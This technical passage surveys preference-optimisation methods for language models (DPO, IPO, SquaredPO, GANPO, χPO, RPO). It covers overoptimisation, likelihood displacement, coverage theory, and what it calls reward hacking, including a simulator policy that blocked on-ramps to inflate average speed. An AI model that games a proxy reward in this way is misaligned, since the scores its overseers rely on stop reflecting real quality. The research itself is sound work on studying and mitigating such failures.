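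The loss permits this outcome but doesn't require it. If A, B and C each had a separate logit, a DPO update would raise A's, lower B's and leave C's unchanged, so C would not end up with most of the probability. In a language model, the same parameters affect all three, so an update meant for A and B also changes C.

### Labels that all agree

If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, the correct value of βm is 1. But most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the observed frequency is either 0% or 100%, and σ(βm) reaches 100% only when the margin is infinite. Collecting three labels per pair only partly solves this, because three independent judges would still all choose A 39% of the time. Raising β makes the loss fall faster as the margin grows, but the loss still doesn't stop falling at any finite margin.

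A separate reward model fitted to the same pair has the same problem with its scores. But the reinforcement learning stage would still penalise the policy for KL divergence from the reference model, measured on the policy's own responses, and DPO has no such stage.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the loss with

(m − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ plays the part of β. With τ = 0.1, the target margin is 5, which means that training should multiply the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by e⁵, or 148. If the margin overshoots, the loss rises and training pulls it back. IPO therefore limits how far unanimous labels can drive the two responses apart. It still doesn't fix the level of either probability. With a target of 1.74, the two policies in the table with that margin would both have an IPO loss of zero, including the one that answers C 90% of the time.

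### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO, IPO and SLiC in 2024 on the Reddit summarisation task. SLiC's loss, max(0, 1 − βm), becomes zero once βm reaches 1. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

For all three losses, win rates rose as the policy moved away from the reference model, then fell as the KL kept growing. With a weak constraint, most runs of the largest model reached their best win rate after 25% of a single epoch and got worse over the rest of it. Each example appeared at most once during that epoch, so memorisation of repeated data can't explain the decline.

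The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also described these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. A quadratic in the square root of the KL, the form they used for best-of-n, did about as well, so the experiment doesn't establish which curve is right.

IPO reached lower KLs than DPO and SLiC at the same β and was less prone to overoptimisation, showing little or none at 6.9 billion parameters. SLiC performed about as well as DPO, although its loss also stops increasing the margin at a finite value. A finite target alone therefore probably doesn't explain IPO's advantage. IPO also reduces margins that overshoot the target, which may matter more. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KLs than the larger models and began to overoptimise almost at once.

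The policies exploited response length, among other features. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a policy's response predicted its implicit reward. Length explained more of the variation in reward for the smallest model than for the larger ones, and more for every model when the KL budget was small. They hypothesise that a policy with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features in the data. They also tested a length-corrected version of DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL but didn't prevent the decline, and may have made it worse.

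Neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking responses reliably indicated which policies were good. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had almost no correlation with win rate. For IPO the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest loss could easily pick one from well after win rate had peaked.

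Llama-3.2-3B also peaked early, as Pythia did. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trained it on the same task and used a reward model as a measure of true quality. With β = 0.01, quality under DPO and several variants peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined.

### Why the chosen response loses probability

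The fall in the chosen response's probability also happens in ordinary training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls even as the loss falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

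To rule out complicated explanations, they trained on one prompt at a time, with one-token responses. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table shows the chosen token's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts, and lists some of the tokens whose probability rose.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Before | Lowest | Tokens that gained |
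|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The probability mostly went to harmless alternative spellings of the chosen token when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but it often went to tokens that meant the opposite when the two had similar meanings. Results were similar with IPO and with models that had skipped SFT, which suggests that neither the DPO loss nor SFT was the cause.

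The cause is how the network computes its logits. It turns the text so far into a vector h, and each token v has a vector W_v. The token's logit is the inner product of W_v and h. Training on a pair moves h in the direction W_chosen − W_rejected, so any other token's logit also rises to the extent that its vector points the same way.

In a made-up example, each vector is a single number that measures how negative the token is, with −2 for Yes, 2 for No and 3 for Never. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves h in the direction 2 − 3 = −1. A step of size 1 raises the logit of Yes by 2 and lowers those of No and Never by 2 and 3. If the probabilities of Yes, No and Never began at 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, they are now 0.863, 0.134 and 0.003. The loss has improved because No is now 46 times as likely as Never, up from 17 times. But the step made h less negative in meaning, which also lowered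 the probability of No and made Yes the most likely token.

For longer responses, the vectors h at each position matter as well. Razin and colleagues add them up over the chosen response to get s_w and over the rejected one to get s_l, and define the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score as

s_w · s_l − s_w · s_w.

A higher CHES score should predict more displacement, meaning a larger fall in the probability of the chosen response. The supporting theory assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding independently, which is false for a real network, so the score needs an empirical test. In one such test, the preference pairs in UltraFeedback were ranked by CHES score, and models were trained on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring group. The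 number of edits separating the two responses, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the fall.

### A refusal dataset that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one response was a refusal, it was marked as preferred. If both or neither were, a reward model chose between them. Training had no competing goal, such as helpfulness.

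Refusal rates on the training prompts nevertheless fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The models already refused most of these requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both the preferred and dispreferred responses were refusals. Training on such a pair lowers the probability of one refusal relative to another, much like training a model to prefer "No" to "Never", and compliant responses became more likely.

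Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term on the chosen responses also prevented the drop but raised the rates less. The filter worked only when it kept no more than 15% of the pairs, so it discards most of the data. It mainly removed pairs with two responses of the same type. A developer could remove many of these by hand in a task as clear-cut as refusal, but the score may be more useful where responses are harder to sort.

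The starting models generated the responses, so a mismatch between the dataset and the reference model didn't cause the problem. Training on a pair of responses that the reference model is likely to write can still shift the policy toward different outputs if the two responses are too similar.

### Some of the fall is expected

A drop in the chosen responses' likelihood is not always a sign of trouble. Developers often train the reference model with SFT on the chosen responses before they run DPO. If that model matches the distribution of chosen responses, then

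average of log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π),

which can't be positive. The average must therefore fall as soon as the policy moves at all. For example, suppose the reference model gives two good answers a probability of 0.5 each and both are equally common among the chosen responses. Moving to 0.6 and 0.4 changes the average log-probability by ½ log 1.2 + ½ log 0.8 = −0.02, though neither answer is worse than the other.

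Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the size of this fall, using held-out pairs, and got the same hump-shaped curve as before. Win rates rose as the likelihood of the chosen responses dropped, then declined as it dropped further. They conclude that some decrease is necessary for improvement. That depends on the initial SFT stage, because a reference model that gives the chosen responses little probability leaves more room to raise it.

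Razin and colleagues likewise expect displacement to be benign in much general instruction training, where DPO has worked well. The size of a drop in probability doesn't show whether it is harmless. Llama's probability of "Yes" fell by 0.96, but that probability moved to other ways of writing "yes", while Gemma's smaller loss of 0.21 went partly to the opposite answer. A developer would therefore have to check what the policy now writes.

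The probability of chosen responses may also keep falling as training continues. When Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO for four epochs on Reddit summaries, 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. The trained model's win rate against the starting model fell below 50% in the second epoch.

### Two errors from thin coverage

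Displacement can occur even when every label is correct. Rare responses are a further problem because the only evidence about them may be a few labels that are misleading by chance. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) describe two resulting errors, which they call Type I and Type II reward hacking.

In the Type I error, training overrates a poor response. The dataset compares it with a good response only once, and the poor one wins by chance, as response C could in the toy case. DPO then raises the poor response's probability relative to the good one's without accounting for how little evidence there is. In the Type II error, training underrates a good response that the reference model already favours. The response loses its only comparison by chance, and training makes the policy worse than the reference model.

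Rashidinejad and Tian prove that DPO and IPO are vulnerable to both errors, using simple problems with three responses and no prompts. In these problems, the trained policy can fall short of the best available one by more than 0.15 for Type I and more than 0.1 for Type II, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Each shortfall occurs with a probability of at least 1/(e(1 + e)), about 10%, however large the dataset is, because the rare response stays rare as the dataset grows. For DPO, both results hold at any β. These are worst cases chosen for the proof, and they don't show how often real datasets contain such errors.

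Guarding against Type I errors means distrusting responses that the data barely cover, even if they are common under the reference model, but guarding against Type II errors means trusting the reference model on those same responses. A single penalty for distance from the reference model can't do both when the responses in the dataset came from other models.

The proposed method, POWER-DL, has two parts. The first, POWER, drops the reference model from the loss, divides each log-probability by the response's length, and adds an SFT term on the chosen responses. The second part lets each label drift during training towards the value at which its pair would stop affecting the policy. The policy learns the preference in a frequent pair before the label has drifted far, but the label of a rare pair reaches that value before the policy has moved far from its starting preference.

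The next table gives length-adjusted win rates, in percent, against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions. The models are versions of Llama-3-8B. "Existing" responses came with the dataset, and "own" responses were written by the starting model.

| Method | HelpSteer2, existing | HelpSteer2, own | UltraFeedback, existing | UltraFeedback, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.0 | 33.4 | 4.8 | 33.4 |
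| DPO | 18.5 | 40.9 | 22.5 | 44.2 |
| IPO | 20.1 | 43.0 | 10.6 | 36.6 |
| POWER | 29.6 | 43.5 | 23.7 | 46.9 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 49.0 |

Changing the labels adds two to four points in every column. POWER's largest lead over DPO is on the existing HelpSteer2 responses, where one would also expect thin coverage to do the most damage, because there are only about 7,000 pairs and they come from other sources. Part of that lead probably comes from the adjustment for length, since SimPO, which also divides by length but has no SFT term, scored 25.4 there. IPO scores higher than DPO on HelpSteer2 but much lower on UltraFeedback, so a fixed margin does not solve the problem in general.

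The theory behind the changing labels depends on how often each pair occurs, but almost every pair of long texts occurs only once. In a language model, the method must therefore rely on similar pairs to move the shared parameters in the same direction. The results suggest that this works to some extent, but the proof doesn't cover it.

### Three repairs and what they restrain

Later methods try to restore the missing constraint while still training on fixed pairs. Nguyen and colleagues change how much each pair counts, and Pipano and colleagues change how the loss measures a probability ratio. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty on the model's internal vectors.

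*Importance sampling* starts from what the DPO loss looks like near the reference model, where

−log σ(βm) ≈ 0.693 − βm/2 + β²m²/8.

The middle term rewards a larger margin and the last term restrains it. If the responses were sampled from the current policy, the average gradient of m² would match that of the reverse KL, up to a constant, so the last term would restrain the policy as the developer wanted. When the responses come from the reference model, the gradients match only while the policy stays close to that model. Further away, the squared term itself starts to lower the probability of both responses.

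The correction multiplies each pair's update by π(y_w)π(y_l)/(π_ref(y_w)π_ref(y_l)), up to a cap that keeps a few pairs from dominating. In the toy case, this weight is 0.2 for the policy that shifts B to A and 0.002 for the one that shifts both to C. A pair therefore has almost no effect on the policy once both its responses have become very unlikely. The code has to treat the weight as a constant, because otherwise training could reduce the loss by making both responses rare.

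On Reddit summaries at β = 0.01, the corrected version of DPO kept improving or levelled off where ordinary DPO declined. It stopped at a KL of about 30 nats, which is still large compared with the earlier examples. At β = 0.1 it moved further than the other methods and performed better. Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping without an evaluation set. Like early stopping, the correction keeps pairs with tiny weights from pushing the policy further away but doesn't bring it back. The weight calculation also assumes that the reference model wrote the responses, so the weights would be wrong for a dataset like UltraFeedback.

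On the Anthropic dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred answers from the model trained with the correction to the dataset's chosen answers in 74.0% of comparisons, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the correction beat DPO only slightly (6.3% to 5.8%), and chi-squared preference optimisation did better than both, at 6.9%.

The repair in Pipano and colleagues replaces the KL penalty with another member of a family called *f-divergences*, which have the form

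Σ π_ref(y) · f(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The KL divergence uses f(t) = t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. This does no harm when the penalty covers all responses, because their probabilities must sum to one. But the DPO loss is equally consistent with a penalty that covers only the dataset's responses, and that penalty is smallest when each of them is at 37% of its reference probability. If some unlabelled response has a reward at least as high as theirs, the best policy under this narrower penalty gives every labelled response 37% or less of its reference probability. Pipano and colleagues therefore look for an f that is lowest at 1 or above, which they call *displacement-resistant*. They choose f(t) = ½(log t)², which is lowest at exactly 1, and call the resulting method SquaredPO. SquaredPO replaces each log-ratio, log t, in the DPO loss with (log t)/t.

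They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare the results with the starting model. The table shows win rates in percent.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | Chi-squared preference optimisation | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 34.7 |

SquaredPO avoids DPO's collapse, but it barely improves on the model before training. Pipano and colleagues used a standard DPO value for β without tuning it for SquaredPO, so a different value might work better. Chosen responses still lost probability on average, though less than under DPO. Only 4.21% of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch kept losing probability throughout training.

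Pipano and colleagues attribute the improvement to a penalty that strengthens as a response becomes rare, since dividing by t acts like a larger β. The toy case suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. At β = 1, the SquaredPO margin is 8.7 for the policy that shifts B to A and 186 for the one that shifts both to C, so the loss is still lower for the worse policy. A likelier reason is that SquaredPO leaves little loss to reduce after a much smaller change in the policy. At β = 0.01, DPO needs a margin of 300 nats to bring the loss down to 0.05. SquaredPO reaches the same loss by cutting the rejected response to 1.4% of its reference probability, with the chosen one unchanged. This is consistent with Pipano and colleagues' proof that an f with its lowest point at 1 or above is necessary to prevent displacement, since they don't prove that it is sufficient.

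Jiang and colleagues object to measuring closeness by token probabilities. "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" share no words but mean much the same, while "Hit there" is one letter away from "Hi there" but means something else. Their method, GANPO, compares the last-layer vectors that the policy and the reference model compute for the same response. Two more networks, one for chosen responses and one for rejected ones, learn to distinguish the policy's vectors from the reference model's, and training penalises the policy when they succeed.

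GANPO uses only responses from the dataset, but it could also restrain unlabelled ones, because the last-layer vector determines the logits of every possible next token. In the example of No and Never, the movement of this vector raised the probability of "Yes". But the penalty compares the two sets of vectors as groups, so an individual vector can still move a lot.

After training on UltraFeedback, Gemma2-2B-it had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 29.7% with GANPO and 27.8% with DPO alone. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had 33.9% and 32.3%. These gains were small and depended on the design. With a simpler discriminating network, or a fixed squared distance between the vectors, Gemma did slightly worse than under plain DPO. The benefit was clearer when sampling was more random. In a test of exact instruction-following, DPO's accuracy dropped by nearly 20 points as the sampling temperature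 rose from 0 to 1, while GANPO's dropped less. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method ties the policy to the reference model's way of representing text, including its flaws.

None of the three fixes estimates how much evidence the dataset contains about a given response. Importance sampling and SquaredPO act on the ratio of the policy to the reference model, and GANPO acts on the distance between the two models' vectors. All three can therefore raise the probability of a response that won its only comparison by luck. Preventing this requires a measure of uncertainty, such as the disagreement between separately trained policies that Barla and colleagues use.

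## Chi-squared penalties and the theory of coverage

Theorists of offline reinforcement learning use a *coverage coefficient* to measure how much evidence a dataset holds about a policy. Huang and colleagues define it as the ratio of the policy's probability to the data distribution's, averaged over the policy's own responses:

κ(π) = E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], with y drawn from π.

The formula uses π_ref on the assumption that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset. A policy identical to the reference model has a coefficient of 1. A policy that always gives the same response, which has a probability of 1% under the reference model, has a coefficient of 100.

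### How coverage limits the error in a reward estimate

The coefficient is closely related to the chi-squared divergence, which Huang and colleagues write as

D(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ Σ π_ref(y) · (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)².

Expanding the square gives three sums equal to κ(π), −2 and 1, so D = ½(κ(π) − 1), or κ(π) = 1 + 2D. Many papers define the divergence without the ½, and under that definition the coefficient is one plus the divergence.

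This quantity matters because it limits how badly a reward model can mislead a policy. Let e(y) be the error in the learned score of response y, and let ε² be the average of e² over the reference model's responses. Fitting the reward model to enough comparisons makes ε² small. The policy's own average error is the average of (π/π_ref) · |e| over the reference model's responses, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

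average of |e| under π ≤ √(κ(π) · ε²).

Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so the formal version concerns the error in the estimated reward difference between a response from the policy and one from the reference model.

In the toy case, the reward model is wrong only about response C, which has a reference probability of 0.001 and gets a score of 10 instead of 0. So ε² is 0.001 · 100 = 0.1.

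| Policy | KL (nats) | Coverage coefficient | Largest possible average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Always A | 0.11 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Best policy under a KL penalty, β = 2 | 0.31 | 8.2 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Always C | 6.9 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

The policy in the third row has moved only 0.31 nats, but its coefficient of 8.2 allows an average error of up to 0.91, close to the actual error of 0.86. The limit is loose for the policy that always answers A, because the limit allows for errors on any answer and the reward model happens to be accurate on A.

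The coefficient can become enormous for long responses. Suppose a policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.01 nats at every token, and the tokens are independent. The coefficient for one token is then about 1.02. Coefficients multiply across tokens, so the coefficient for the whole response is about 52 at 200 tokens and 400 million at 1,000. KL divergences add, so the total KL is only 2 nats at 200 tokens and 10 at 1,000. A chi-squared penalty on whole responses therefore allows much less change per token in a long answer than in a short one.

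### Covering every policy or only the one to match

A guarantee in this field gives the number of comparisons a method needs before its policy is almost as good as some other policy, called the comparator. A method that picks the policy with the highest learned score can wrongly pick any candidate whose score is inflated. Its guarantee therefore requires the data to cover every candidate, and the number of comparisons grows with the largest coefficient among them. In the toy case, the largest coefficient is 1,000, for the policy that always answers C. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier work showed that PPO and DPO have this weakness, at least for a simple class of policies built from known features.

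A pessimistic method judges each policy by a low estimate of its value, so poor coverage counts against it. An inflated score for C then does little harm, and only the comparator needs good coverage. If the comparator always answers A, its coefficient is 1.11. With enough comparisons, the method also can't end up much worse than the reference model, whose coefficient is 1. However, the method avoids rare responses, including any that might have been excellent.

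### A different link function

Chi-squared preference optimisation, which Huang and colleagues call χPO, builds this pessimism into the DPO loss. DPO takes the logarithm of each response's probability ratio z = π/π_ref, and χPO uses the link function

φ(z) = z + log z.

The loss for a pair is −log σ(βφ(z_w) − βφ(z_l)), where z_w and z_l are the ratios π(y)/π_ref(y) for the chosen and rejected responses. The link function φ comes from a penalty of β times the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. Under that penalty, the best policy satisfies r(y) = βφ(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + Z. Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the two rewards, as in DPO.

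The chi-squared part supplies the pessimism, but the KL part is needed for the substitution. Under a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy may give several poor responses zero probability, and their different rewards then can't be recovered from the policy. The logarithm from the KL part keeps every probability positive because it goes to minus infinity as z approaches zero. Any positive weight on the KL part, up to the weight on the chi-squared part, gives the same guarantee.

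The method also clips the difference βφ(z_w) − βφ(z_l) to the range [−2R, 2R], where R is the largest possible reward. The best policy under the penalty always keeps the difference within this range, so a value outside it comes from an extreme probability ratio rather than a real difference in quality.

The two penalties differ most on responses with high scores. Under the KL penalty, the best policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about e^(R/β). Under the combined penalty, the factor is at most 1 + R/β, up to a constant. For R/β = 10, these limits are about 22,000 and 11, ignoring the constant.

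### The toy case with both penalties

At β = 1, each response's ratio t satisfies t + log t = score − Z. The three probabilities add up to one when Z is −0.073, which makes the ratios 1.04 for A, 0.59 for B and 7.99 for C. The policy answers A 93.3% of the time, B 5.9% and C 0.8%, for a true reward of 0.933. The KL penalty alone gave 0.100 at this setting, but it restrains the policy less at the same β. The table compares the two over a wide range of β.

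| β | C under KL | True reward under KL | C under chi-squared plus KL | True reward under chi-squared plus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25% | 0.907 | 0.15% | 0.904 |
| 4 | 0.96% | 0.912 | 0.24% | 0.910 |
| 2 | 8.6% | 0.857 | 0.41% | 0.918 |
| 1 | 89.6% | 0.100 | 0.80% | 0.933 |
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | 0.000 | 1.6% | 0.953 |
| 0.3 | nearly 100% | 0.000 | 2.8% | 0.962 |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 0.000 | 8.7% | 0.913 |
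| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 0.000 | 89% | 0.109 |

At its best setting, near β = 0.3, the combined penalty gets about 60% of the available improvement over the reference model, compared with an eighth for KL at its best. It also leaves more room for error in choosing β, since its policy beats the reference model at any β above about 0.09, while KL needs a β of at least 2.6. This is because C's probability grows roughly in proportion to 1/β under the combined penalty but exponentially in 1/β under KL, so a weak combined penalty can move probability from B to A before C dominates.

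The combined penalty still fails when β is small enough, and best-of-4 sampling, which reached 0.996, does better than any row of the table. The penalty's caution would also reduce the reward if C's score were accurate. With a true reward of 10 for C, the policy at β = 1 would get 1.01 under the combined penalty and 9.06 under KL.

### What the loss leaves to an assumption

The table assumes that the penalty applies to all three responses, but the χPO loss, like DPO's, includes only the responses in the dataset. In the earlier example with a single pair, where A is preferred to B, DPO at β = 1 had the same loss of 0.162 for a policy that shifts probability from B to A and for one that shifts it from both to C. With the new link and no clipping, the first policy, which is better, has a loss of 0.069 and the second has a loss of 0.149, because the term z in the link lowers the loss when the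 chosen response stays probable. But the policy that gives A and B almost no probability has an even lower loss of 0.009.

The theory excludes that third policy by assuming that, for every candidate policy, βφ(π/π_ref) differs by at most some number V between any two responses, labelled or not. The third policy makes C 990 times as likely as before, which implies a reward of about 997 for C. Huang and colleagues point out that the assumption holds if one builds the candidate policies from reward functions with a limited range. They concede that enforcing it on an arbitrary set of policies may be impractical, since one would have to check the probabilities of every pair of responses. Clipping the loss on labelled pairs does not enforce this limit on unlabelled responses.

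They also analyse a version that doesn't need the assumption. The developer fits an ordinary reward model with a limited range, then trains the policy on its own responses with an explicit chi-squared penalty. The penalty replaces the ratio π/π_ref with π/(π_ref + ηπ), which can't exceed 1/η, and this keeps one very rare response from dominating the estimate. This version needs prompts and fresh samples but no new labels. It is closer to the calculation in the table but less simple than DPO.

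### The main theorem

For a well-chosen β, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V · e^(2R) · √(κ(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n).

Here J is average true reward, π̂ is the trained policy, π* is the comparator, n is the number of comparisons, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The bound includes only the comparator's coverage coefficient. Matching a comparator with a coefficient of 4 as closely as one with a coefficient of 1 takes four times as many comparisons.

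For other values of β, the bound has two more terms. One is β · κ(π*), which comes from too much caution, and the other is proportional to 1/(βn) and comes from trusting the reward estimate too much. The best β depends on κ(π*), which the developer doesn't know. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n removes the need to know κ(π*), but the bound then contains κ(π*) instead of its square root.

Besides the limit V, the theorem assumes that the reference model generated both responses in every pair, which is false for datasets such as UltraFeedback. It also assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and R, that the candidate policies include the best policy under the combined penalty, and that training finds the true minimum of the loss.

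The factor e^(2R) makes the bound useless for planning how much data to collect. The required number of comparisons grows with the square of this factor, so raising R from 1 to 5 multiplies that number by about nine million, even if V stays the same. Huang and colleagues note that this dependence comes from the Bradley-Terry model and appears in all earlier results. When one response is far better than another, nearly every judge prefers it, so the labels contain little information about how much better it is.

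Coverage of one good policy is also not enough if preferences can go in circles, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues construct two problems of this general kind in which the policy worth matching is at most twice as likely as the data distribution to give any response. Any algorithm has an expected error of at least 1/8, on a scale from 0 to 2, in at least one of these problems, however many comparisons it has. A version of χPO in which the policy plays against itself has a guarantee, but only if the data cover a good reply to every policy.

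### Results on Reddit summaries

To test the method, Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4o then compared the final models' summaries with those in the dataset on 512 prompts. The table gives win rates in percent, with the standard error over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
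| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

With one epoch at β = 0.05, a standard setting for DPO, χPO and DPO show no clear difference. χPO's advantage is that it degrades little with a weak penalty or long training, which matches the pattern in the toy case. In the closely tracked two-epoch run, DPO peaked after about half an epoch, so a developer who stopped early would have lost less than the table suggests. Pipano and colleagues' four-epoch comparison with Llama-3-8B followed the same pattern.

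The experiment is a weaker test of the chi-squared penalty than it first appears. Very large ratios made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues replaced z in the link with z^α, limited its range, and searched over a few values of α and of the weight on the logarithm. According to the settings they list, five of the six χPO rows used α = ¼, which corresponds to a divergence intermediate between KL and chi-squared. They report no similar search for DPO. The results therefore support a penalty stronger than KL, but not chi-squared in particular.

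### The SFT term as a form of pessimism

Some developers combine DPO with an SFT loss on the chosen responses to keep those responses from losing probability. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) show that this loss can also be a form of pessimism. They start from a reward function that fits the preference labels while implying as little improvement as possible over some baseline responses. It minimises the usual loss on the comparisons plus η times the difference between the best KL-penalised score that any policy can reach under that reward function and the average reward of the baseline responses. Subtracting the baseline is necessary because comparisons only determine differences in reward.

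The second quantity turns out to be an SFT loss. Under a reward function r, the best penalised score is β log Z, and r itself equals β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z, where π is the best policy for r. Subtracting the baseline's average reward therefore leaves β times the baseline's average of −log π, plus a constant. The method, regularised preference optimisation (RPO), minimises

DPO loss + ηβ · E[−log π(y | x)], with y drawn from the baseline.

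The added term penalizes a policy for giving the baseline's responses very little probability, which implies a large improvement over them. Liu and colleagues use the chosen responses as the baseline in their experiments.

In the example with one pair, setting ηβ to 0.1 raises the loss from 0.162 to 0.164 for the policy that shifts B to A. It raises the loss to 0.394 for the policy that shifts both to C and to 0.472 for the one that abandons A and B, so the loss now ranks the three policies correctly. In DPO, β changes only how strongly each pair pulls the policy towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The SFT term changes the direction of the update, because it adds a separate upward pull on the chosen response. In the reported experiments with two Zephyr chat models, DPO made the chosen responses much less likely, RPO greatly reduced that fall, and RPO beat DPO on MT-Bench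 and AlpacaEval 2.

The guarantee has the same general form as the one for χPO. With N comparisons, the shortfall from a comparator shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and otherwise depends only on how well the data cover that comparator and the baseline, and on the comparator's KL from the reference model. The coverage coefficient is different, and measures how much larger the error of any reward function under consideration can be on the comparator's responses than on the dataset's. It can therefore be small even for responses missing from the data, as long as the reward functions have to score them in the same way as responses that are present. The proof also allows the dataset's responses to come from models other than the reference model, so it fits UltraFeedback better than the χPO theorem does.

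But the theorem applies directly to a procedure that picks the best policy against the worst reward function, whereas RPO picks the reward function first. Liu and colleagues prove that the two agree if the set of reward functions is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members, or meets a weaker condition. Linear models satisfy this requirement, but the set of functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally doesn't.

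Huang and colleagues use that gap to build a counterexample. One of its prompts has a safe response with reward ½, which the reference model gives half the time, and two rare responses, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The only two reward functions in the set differ in which rare response gets the reward of 1. With n comparisons, each rare response has a reference probability of 1/(2n), and there is at least a 6% chance that neither appears in the data. Both functions then fit the labels equally well. The SFT term can't separate them either, because the two resulting policies give the safe response the same probability. If the wrong function is chosen, the policy favours the response with reward 0.

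A large β would limit this damage, so the problem includes a second prompt on which a large β also causes a shortfall. If β is at most 1/(2 log n), the average shortfall is at least 1/16 when the bad event happens. If β is larger, the shortfall is at least 0.043/log n, and lowering that bound to 0.001 would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ comparisons. On the same problem, the shortfall for χPO shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

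If the set also contained the average of the two reward functions, the counterexample would fail. The average gives both rare responses a reward of ½. It fits the labels just as well and implies less improvement, so RPO would select it and no longer favour the worthless response. A large network can probably represent something close to that average. The counterexample shows that the guarantee does not hold for every set of reward functions, but it is weak evidence that the SFT term fails in ordinary training.

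*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines the same term with a penalty on length and an adjustable error for each label. The error terms have their own penalty, λ. When λ is below 1, it limits each pair's influence on the policy to a fraction λ of the maximum, so a mislabelled pair that contradicts the rest of the data does less damage.

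### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

The theory so far treats a wrong score as the result of too few comparisons. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, allow the score to be wrong for any reason, including a badly designed formula. They call the score a *proxy* for the true reward if the two have a positive correlation r on the behaviour of a reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy.

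One example is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars influence the flow. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. A policy trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the change in true reward. Let G be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, and let σ_proxy and σ_true be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Then

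change in true reward ≥ (σ_true / r) · (G/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

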